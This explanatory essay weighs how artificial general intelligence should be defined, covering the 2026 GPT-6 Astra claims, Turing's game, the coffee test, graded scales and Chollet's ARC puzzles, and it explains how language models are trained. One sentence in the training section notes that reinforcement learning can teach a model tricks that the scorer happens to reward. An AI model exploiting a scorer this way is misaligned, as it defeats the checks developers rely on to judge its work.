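# Defining artificial general intelligence: concrete achievements, remaining failures and arguments from training

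## What is in dispute, and how current AI systems are trained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human, but researchers have never agreed on what exactly would qualify. The disagreement became hard to ignore in September 2026, when two prominent executives said that such a system now existed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports his claim and the pushback from researchers.

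In these remarks neither man defined AGI or named a test that a system would have to pass. Brockman said, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Before the launch he had told an interviewer that AI would cross most people's threshold with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*). In April he had put himself at "70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*), a figure that is hard to interpret without an agreed definition of AGI.

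As grounds, he pointed to models that solve century-old mathematical problems and that people can use to speed up the economy and help in their own lives, according to Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, which cites the Guardian. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, adds Astra's ability to operate a user's computer. These may be good reasons to be impressed, but without a rule for how much is enough, nobody can check whether they justify the AGI label. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI itself made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" while allowing that it was "sort of" here.

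Huang based his claim on the pace of OpenAI's progress over four years and on the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems behind Astra. It was his second declaration of the year that AGI had arrived. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In between, he had said that AGI did not matter, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. Nvidia sells the chips, which is a reason to give his word little weight, but not a reason to think the claim is false.

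### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when the American physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that would rival the human brain and could do military and industrial work that otherwise needs human intelligence. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the phrase in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says it appealed to some researchers who felt, after successes such as the chess computer Deep Blue, that their colleagues were training machines for single tasks and had lost sight of the original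 goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing the real work and everybody else.

So the "general" in AGI at first meant breadth, and the human level was only a landmark. Goertzel still calls that level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In the same article Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that reading AGI arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made that case in a 2023 essay. Common definitions have also dropped physical tasks, once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, so that AGI came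 to mean, in Mitchell's account, what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Many people now use the term for something well above human ability. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Four kinds of criterion

Much of the quarrel over Astra is a quarrel about which evidence counts, and the candidates fall into four kinds.

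Some people define AGI by achievements. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. In the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Solving a mathematical problem or writing a bestselling novel would be narrower criteria of the same kind. All of these criteria are positive, meaning that a system meets them by doing something.

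Others apply a negative criterion and withhold the label "AGI" because of something the system lacks or cannot do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Goertzel gets more done with Astra but finds that it lacks a creative spark.

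Some people also refuse to call current systems AGI because of how they are trained. The news site The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Brockman saw a "line of sight" to AGI through text models, while Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the field's best-known researchers, argue that large language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. Their claim is a forecast about what these systems will be able to do, so results could prove it wrong. Some critics hold the stronger view that a system trained to predict text cannot understand anything, whatever it achieves.

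Finally, there is process, meaning how a system arrives at a result. Mitchell objects to testing machines with exams such as the bar exam because the results don't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, complains in Musser's article that today's models use vast computing power for even the simplest query and first had to be trained on the entire internet. The first complaint concerns process, while the second concerns training. People mostly cite process to deny a system credit for a result, but it can also be a requirement, for instance that a system solve a problem by a method that carries over to new problems. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately left process out of the scale of AGI levels they proposed in 2023, and graded systems only on what they can do.

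### What one case can settle

A positive criterion requires a system to do a particular task at least once, so one verified success meets it, and later failures do not undo that success. A negative criterion requires that no failures remain, meaning that the system can do every task that people can do, so one failure is enough to rule a system out. No finite number of successes can confirm that a system meets the negative criterion, because there is always a task that nobody has tried.

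Suppose an examiner could draw tasks at random from everything people can do, and the system fails on a share p of them. The chance that it passes n tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 when n = 300 and p = 0.01. A clean record on 300 tasks therefore leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. Thirty times as many tasks would lower that limit only to about 0.03 per cent, and no number of tasks would lower it to zero. Even this calculation makes the generous assumption that tasks can be drawn at random, when nobody has a list of everything people can do.

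Someone who argues that a system is AGI because it solved T must also show that doing T is sufficient for AGI, and someone who argues that a system is not AGI because it failed at t must also show that doing t is necessary. Most of the disagreement is over these second premises. Achievements are easier to establish than failures, but that alone does not make achievement the better criterion.

OpenAI's charter definition fits neither pattern. It requires a system to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, which means more than half by some measure, so a single success or failure is not enough to show whether a system qualifies. Somebody has to list the work and weigh it, and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that deciding what counts as economically valuable is already a value judgement.

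Criteria based on training or process require other kinds of evidence. How a developer trained a system is a matter of record, so no later achievement can refute the stronger form of the training argument. Its defenders may see this as a strength, while its opponents may see it as a sign that the argument is no longer about ability. The process a system uses to reach an answer usually isn't recorded, so investigators have to infer it by changing the problem slightly and checking whether the system still answers correctly, or by examining the model's internal workings.

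### From predicting text to acting on a computer

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, the surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again.

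A model's parameters start out random, and so do its predictions. Next-token training improves the predictions using existing text, where the next token is already known. For example, if the last word of "She put the kettle on the stove" is hidden, the model might give "stove" a probability of 0.6. The loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A probability of 0.9 would give a loss of about 0.11, and 0.01 would give about 4.6, so the loss rises steeply as the probability of the right token approaches zero. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a loss of about 11.5. The training software averages the loss over many positions in many texts, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that average, and moves every parameter a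 small step that way. It then repeats the procedure with new text an enormous number of times.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match what people write. Suppose that in sentences like the one above, writers choose "stove" 60 per cent of the time and "hob" 40 per cent. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of about 0.67. One that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 does worse, at about 0.98, because its loss is high whenever "hob" turns up. Training therefore favours true statements only so far as people write them. Matching what people write can still take a good deal of knowledge, when the next token is the result of a calculation or the name of the culprit in a detective story. Agüera y Arcas thinks that this makes next-word prediction a special task, unlike playing chess. Developers then usually train the model further on a smaller collection of sample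 dialogues, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions to it.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using scores for its whole answers. Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24, and the model writes eight answers, two of which give the correct result, 408. An automatic checker gives those two a score of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common recipe, the software subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then shifts the parameters to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The scorer can also be a program that runs the model's code to see whether it works, or a second model that developers have trained to imitate human preferences.

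A model trained with a scorer does not need human-written answers to match, because the scorer only has to recognise a good answer. The model can therefore learn things that were not in its training text, but it can also learn tricks or anything else the scorer happens to reward.

The leading systems of 2026 have gone through both kinds of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pre-training (the next-token stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers and users intend). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, for the first time at OpenAI, other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Reinforcement learning starts from the parameters that next-token training produced, and the finished model still outputs one token at a time. Saying that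 Astra "only predicts the next word" therefore describes the form of its output correctly but omits part of its training.

People rarely use a model on its own. It usually runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. When Astra fills in an online form, the model outputs tokens that mean "click here" or "type this", and the harness carries out the action and returns a picture of the new screen. This repeats until the form is complete. Testers also use harnesses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one that standardises the testing of agents across nine benchmarks, so that differences in the surrounding software are not mistaken for differences between models.

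Such differences can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9 per cent on another harness that let the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. According to Business Standard, the model was the same in both runs.

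Either figure is defensible. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other is closer to how a person plays, because a person remembers the last thing they tried. More help from the harness is not always better. Brockman said in the interview that 卜 summarises that some of the written "skills" OpenAI had used to show its models the right way to do things turned out to hold Astra back. Anyone using a score to decide whether Astra is an AGI has to say whether they are judging the model alone or the model together with its software, a choice that changes the score here by 37 percentage points.

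## The case for deciding by concrete achievements

People who would judge AGI by achievements want a condition that anyone can check afterwards. They name a task that, as far as anyone knows, requires broad intelligence, and wait to see whether a machine does it. They do not consider how developers trained the machine or whether it really understands what it is doing, which they doubt any procedure could determine.

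### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the classic defence of this approach in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" but thought it absurd to settle it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", which would amount to holding an opinion poll. He soon replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

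The interrogator and witness exchange typed messages, so looks and voice don't affect the result, but the interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Because the machine doesn't get the questions in advance, doing well in one game is evidence of many abilities. In his example, the witness takes half a minute to do the sum and gives an answer that is off by 100. Turing may have meant this as a joke, but he also argued that a machine playing well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

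Turing admitted that the imitation game was harder on machines than on people. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once, and a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this a very strong objection, but it only matters if the machine loses. So he treated success in the game as enough to settle the matter, without claiming that a thinking machine would have to succeed.

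Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Later writers often turned this into a pass mark of 30 per cent, though he meant it only as a prediction.

Much of the paper answers people who grant that machines can do many things "but you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He thought these people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useful for only one purpose. He blamed many of those machines' limits on their tiny memories. He thought it would be idiotic to build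 a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream.

He also noticed that if someone showed that a machine could do X and described the method, the critic would usually be unimpressed, because the method, being mechanical, would seem "rather base". This is the best reason for agreeing on a threshold in advance. A critic who has not committed to one can dismiss any achievement once its workings are known.

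The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that another person thinks either, and that we get by with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners already use something like his game when they ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote.

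### Jobs, coffee and bestsellers

Critics of Turing's test complained that it focused too much on language and had no grounding in the physical world. Cohen (2005) observed in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that people who called the test misguided often went on to demand harder and broader tests.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed one that same year. His "employment test", quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample list of 22 jobs includes paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to call this far too difficult. He answered that humans do all of those things, and asked what else they thought "human-level" meant.

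By a rough count, someone could do only nine or ten of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample entirely from a desk. A system that did office work perfectly but had no body would therefore score below one half, though it might meet a definition restricted to work at a computer. Nilsson required only that machines could do the work, not that employers had actually replaced anyone, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests giving machines a vocational exam for every job on an agreed list. It says that no single human could pass them all, but that a machine with general intelligence could train for each one much faster than a person.

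Wozniak's coffee test began with a 2007 interview in which he doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home, the kind of "never" claim Turing had described. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned his doubt into a procedure in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

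Adams and his co-authors chose the task because they thought it almost impossible to cheat. A builder could store a description of every coffee maker on the market, but could not program the movements for every kitchen, cupboard and jar in advance. The only economical way to pass, they argued, would be to give the robot general learning skills, which it could also use for other household chores. They noted that most ten-year-olds can do the task with a little practice.

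Some achievements are memorable enough to serve as thresholds without a test procedure. The best-known list comes from surveys of AI researchers run by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In 2016 they asked 352 researchers when AI milestones would become feasible, showing each researcher only a few. A milestone counted as feasible when a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. The median forecast for a 50 per cent chance was about 2026 for a good high-school history essay, about 2049 for a novel or short story "good enough" for the New York Times bestseller list, and about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates.

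The forecasters were far too cautious about text and mathematics. Essays of that standard were easy to get from ChatGPT by the end of 2022. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, about 25 years ahead of the forecast. But the forecasters also expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do so by the end of that year. Even the people who build these systems could not put the tasks in the right order, which makes it difficult to choose a threshold by asking which tasks are hardest.

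In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers answered, and the milestones now included solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Grace and colleagues also asked about human-level ability in two ways. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that every human occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the first condition ought to imply something very close to the second, yet the dates are 69 years apart. People who accept achievement as the standard still give very different answers depending on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs.

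### Altman's question to Deutsch

Sceptics can also name an achievement that would change their minds. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that the mark of general intelligence is creating new explanations. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, he said that ChatGPT could hold a conversation without being generally intelligent. Sam Altman asked whether he would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8 in his example, worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, including why it chose the problem. Deutsch said that he would, and Altman accepted that as the test.

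Two people who disagreed about present systems had agreed on evidence that would settle the argument, which is rare in this debate. But only success would be evidence about whether a model was an AGI, since every living physicist has failed to solve quantum gravity. Success might also be hard to recognise. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but physicists already have several candidate theories, and the experiments that could decide between them are mostly out of reach. The model's story of how it made the discovery is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a language model has read many scientists' accounts of their discoveries and could write a convincing one that had little to do with how it reached its own result.

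### Grades instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to emphasise achievement without relying on a single feat in their scale of AGI levels. Their first principle is that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes, so a system need not think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI. Another principle, similar to Nilsson's concession about jobs, is that it is enough for a system to be able to do the work, because whether anybody puts it to work also depends on law, cost and public acceptance.

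The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" grades performance and breadth separately. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "expert" and "virtuoso" begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version. The paper rates Deep Blue a virtuoso at a narrow task and the chatbots of the day as "emerging AGI", the lowest general grade. On this scale, no achievement within a single field can make a system general. The paper doesn't settle which tasks a general system must be able to do, or how many.

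Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that AGI should be measured on a scale of time. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would need to recognise objects and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would need to handle exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would need to carry out plans such as founding a company or making a new scientific discovery. A one-year AGI would have to beat people at practically everything, since almost any longer project can be split into parts that take less than a year. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs.

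He chose time because staying coherent over a long task is hard for people, and harder for language models, which drift further from anything in their training as a task goes on. He expected that by the end of 2025 AI systems would write prize-winning short stories and publishable books of 50,000 words, while the best humans would stay ahead at novels, plans lasting several days and scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. The mathematical results of 2026 soon made his prediction about scientific breakthroughs doubtful.

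Ngo's scale gives people who disagree about AGI something to measure, and it splits one dispute into several smaller ones. It also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. The laundry forecast gives reason to doubt this, since folding a shirt takes a shop assistant well under a minute, while a Putnam problem takes a good student about half an hour.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

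In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. They concluded that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes how they reached that view, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, a website for professional philosophers, quotes some of the key passages.

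They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and assume that humans have general intelligence. In their view, we judge whether a person has it by what that person does and says, without looking inside anyone's head. We don't demand perfection, mastery of every field or a particular kind of brain. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", they write, and they think the same should hold for machines. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it.

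Their evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's game tests. For the expert tier, they ask for gold-medal performance at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because few people ever reach it.

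Most of their answers to objections compare the models with people. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases. The models have no body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being thought less intelligent. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a single year. The models act only when prompted, but the four argue that an Oracle of Delphi that accurately answered whatever anyone asked would still be intelligent.

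Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were unpersuaded. Will Conner thought the reply about agency needed more argument. He wrote that, on a plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change, and that the Oracle example works only if one already assumes this view is wrong. Daniel Story thought the definition had shifted from almost everything a human can do, which would include tasks that need movement, to one under which requiring movement is a bias in favour of humans.

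Tim Maudlin raised the older objection that a table large enough to list a good reply to every possible conversation could, in principle, pass any typed test, though nobody would call the table intelligent. The argument is related to Ned Block's "Blockhead". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, many take Blockhead to refute the idea that the right behaviour logically guarantees a mind.

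Maudlin is right if passing a test is meant to define intelligence. But Chen and his co-authors treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the table hardly weakens that evidence because nobody could build it. If a judge could choose each message from only 1,000 sensible ones, a table covering eight messages would need 10²⁴ entries. Maudlin grants that the table is impracticable, but replies that language models show how an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers at a manageable size. That reply assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

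The comparison with individual people is the weaker part of the case. No person is good at everything, but the abilities people lack are mostly ones they never trained for, and nearly everyone shares a wide range of ordinary abilities. Expert results do not show that a model has those abilities too. If it lacks them, it is not comparable to a person who happens to be bad at physics.

### What chess showed

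The main objection to deciding by achievement is that one feat does not show generality, and chess is the standard example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual life. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machines more intelligent than people, as MIRI recounts.

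In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It searched through sequences of legal moves and replies, and scored the resulting positions with a formula for factors such as material and king safety. It then worked backwards from those scores to pick its move, assuming that each player would choose the best option available. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions. Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second, so this would take it about nine seconds. It could look considerably further by skipping lines that could not affect its choice.

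This procedure helps only with chess. As Adams and colleagues put it, Deep Blue could not apply its skill to another kind of problem without substantial reprogramming by people. Newell, Shaw and Simon had foreseen that there might be such a trick, a device as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, which would play excellent chess and teach us little about the mind, though they said nothing of the sort was in sight.

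They wrongly assumed that a task requiring general intelligence in a person would also require it in a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has written on the use of human tests for AI, makes the same point about exams, which are designed to tell people apart, on the assumption that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. Self-driving cars are another example. According to the MIRI article, its author might well have taken one as a sign of AGI in the 1960s, but Google built them partly by mapping almost every road in advance.

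A feat is stronger evidence of generality the more likely a general system is to achieve it compared with a narrow one. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is general, or odds of 1 to 9. If a general system would have a 50 per cent chance of achieving the feat and a narrow one a 1 per cent chance, success multiplies the odds by 50, to 50 to 9, which is a probability of about 85 per cent. But if a trick gives narrow systems a 50 per cent chance as well, the multiplier is 1 and the judge should stay at 10 per cent. In 1958 grandmaster chess seemed to be a feat that a narrow system was unlikely to achieve, but by 1997 it was clear that a narrow system could achieve it too.

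The same calculation supports the appeal to accumulated evidence. Ten independent feats, each twice as likely from a general system as from one that is not general, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which takes the judge from 10 per cent to above 99. If all ten have a single cause, such as similar exam questions in the training text, they count as one feat, and the judge should end up at only about 18 per cent. Much of the disagreement about the *Nature* article is over how far a model's many successes share such a cause.

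Adams and his co-authors worried about a version of this problem, in which a builder could meet a long list of tasks with many separate programs and a switch that picks the right one. Today's language models instead use one set of parameters to write essays, fix code and attempt proofs, so a famous proof from such a model is better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's victory was. A proof from a system built only to prove theorems would be no better evidence than that victory.

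### Passing Turing's test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game much as he described it. Nearly 300 people took part, some of them undergraduates and the rest recruited online. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to say which was the person. If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick the program about half the time.

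Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games, a figure that Johnson also reports. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 per cent. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent and Llama 38 per cent. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, scored 23 per cent.

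Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast that judges would make the right identification no more than 70 per cent of the time. But ELIZA, which understands nothing, fell only seven points short of the same mark, so a pass at that level is weak evidence. GPT-4.5 met the stricter standard of matching a real person only when it played a character, and whoever wrote the character deserves part of the credit. The character was a shy young person, whom judges would not expect to explain chemistry. Most judges spent their five minutes on small talk, whereas in Turing's own example of a convincing exchange an examiner presses a student on the wording of a sonnet.

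The result did not persuade many people that AGI had arrived. Chen and his co-authors put Turing-level conversation in the lowest of their three tiers. Those who favour deciding by achievement can fairly complain that critics drop each threshold as soon as a machine meets it, as Turing predicted. But critics are sometimes right to drop one. After 1997 they could show that the method that won at chess was useless for anything else, and they can similarly point to the small talk and the borrowed persona in the five-minute game. When a critic cannot name such a shortcut and objects only that the method was mechanical, the achievement should count as much as it did before a machine managed it.

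## The case for deciding by what AI systems still cannot do

A person who plays chess at Garry Kasparov's level could learn draughts in an afternoon, but Deep Blue could not. People who judge AGI by a system's failures think this difference matters more than any victory. We assume that a strong mathematician can also follow a recipe or work out an unfamiliar ticket machine, but we have to check whether a computer system that is good at mathematics can do the same. If a system can't do a task that most people find easy, it lacks something that people have, and no number of proofs or essays makes up for it. On this view, a system isn't an AGI until no such tasks remain.

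Judging AI systems by what they still cannot do avoids the problem raised by chess, because a shortcut that wins one contest won't help with everything else that people find easy. It also requires no theory of how minds work.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, worked out the best-known version of the view. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it. Given enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a system can become good at almost any particular task. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a single task, leaving out some weights, his measure is

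generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system has to work out beyond what its training examples provide. Suppose a child and a program reach the same standard at a new card game, and the difficulty is 0.5 for both. If the child starts with 2 units of prior knowledge and needs 3 units of experience, she scores 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1. A program with 1 unit of prior knowledge and 999 of experience scores 0.0005, which is 1/200 of the child's score. In practice the gap would be wider, because so much experience would leave the program less to work out.

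Chollet averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, so a system is intelligent only relative to that range. Nobody can apply the formula directly, because it relies on the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate that length. Chollet therefore needed a test to stand in for the formula.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one participant doubts that this kind of efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but grants that it is a sign of intelligence. This doubt barely weakens the argument from failures, which depends only on efficient learning being one requirement for a general system.

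In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did well on Chollet's test, and people asked whether it was an AGI. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet replied that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI", because o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He said we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

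This turns the search for failures into the test. Looking for a system's weak spots should reveal them much faster than testing it on random tasks, so a long search that finds nothing is better evidence than passes on the same number of random tasks. But the value of that evidence depends on how hard and how cleverly people searched, and Chollet did not say how long they would have to search before everyone agreed that finding failures was impossible.

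### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), began with 1,000 hand-made puzzles. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the second grid in each pair a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and need only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry.

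In one of the public puzzles, each example turns a 3×3 grid into a 9×9 grid made of nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid and in the same arrangement. If a cell is coloured, its block is a copy of the whole small grid. If a cell is black, its block is black. So if the test grid has three coloured cells, the solver must draw three copies of it in the matching blocks and get all 81 cells right. Most people see the rule after two or three examples.

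Every solver gets the same few examples and needs little other knowledge, so the denominator of Chollet's fraction stays roughly constant. The share of puzzles solved can then serve as a proxy for efficiency, provided that nobody has trained the system on thousands of similar puzzles.

Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual contest. AI systems did far worse until o3 passed 75 per cent in a preview. The ARC Prize Foundation was already preparing a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Leading models scored about 3 per cent on it in May 2025, and by the end of that year the contest's winning entry had reached 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. Among the commercial systems that ARC Prize tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent, and the best system that repeatedly revised its own answers scored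 54 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was above 90 per cent by July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and OpenAI reported about 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Failing these puzzles turned out to be more informative than passing them. Willison quotes Chollet as saying of the first set that failure showed "a near-total inability to adapt" to unfamiliar situations, while a pass showed only that a system had some ability to adapt. Results from the 2026 contest support this view. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 against 3,542 other teams, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. In the same contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard,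 according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. That is about twelve times what leading general models had managed in May 2025, yet nobody would call a small puzzle-solver an AGI. Since specialised systems can do well on ARC-AGI-2, a high score is weak evidence of generality, as skill at chess has been since 1997.

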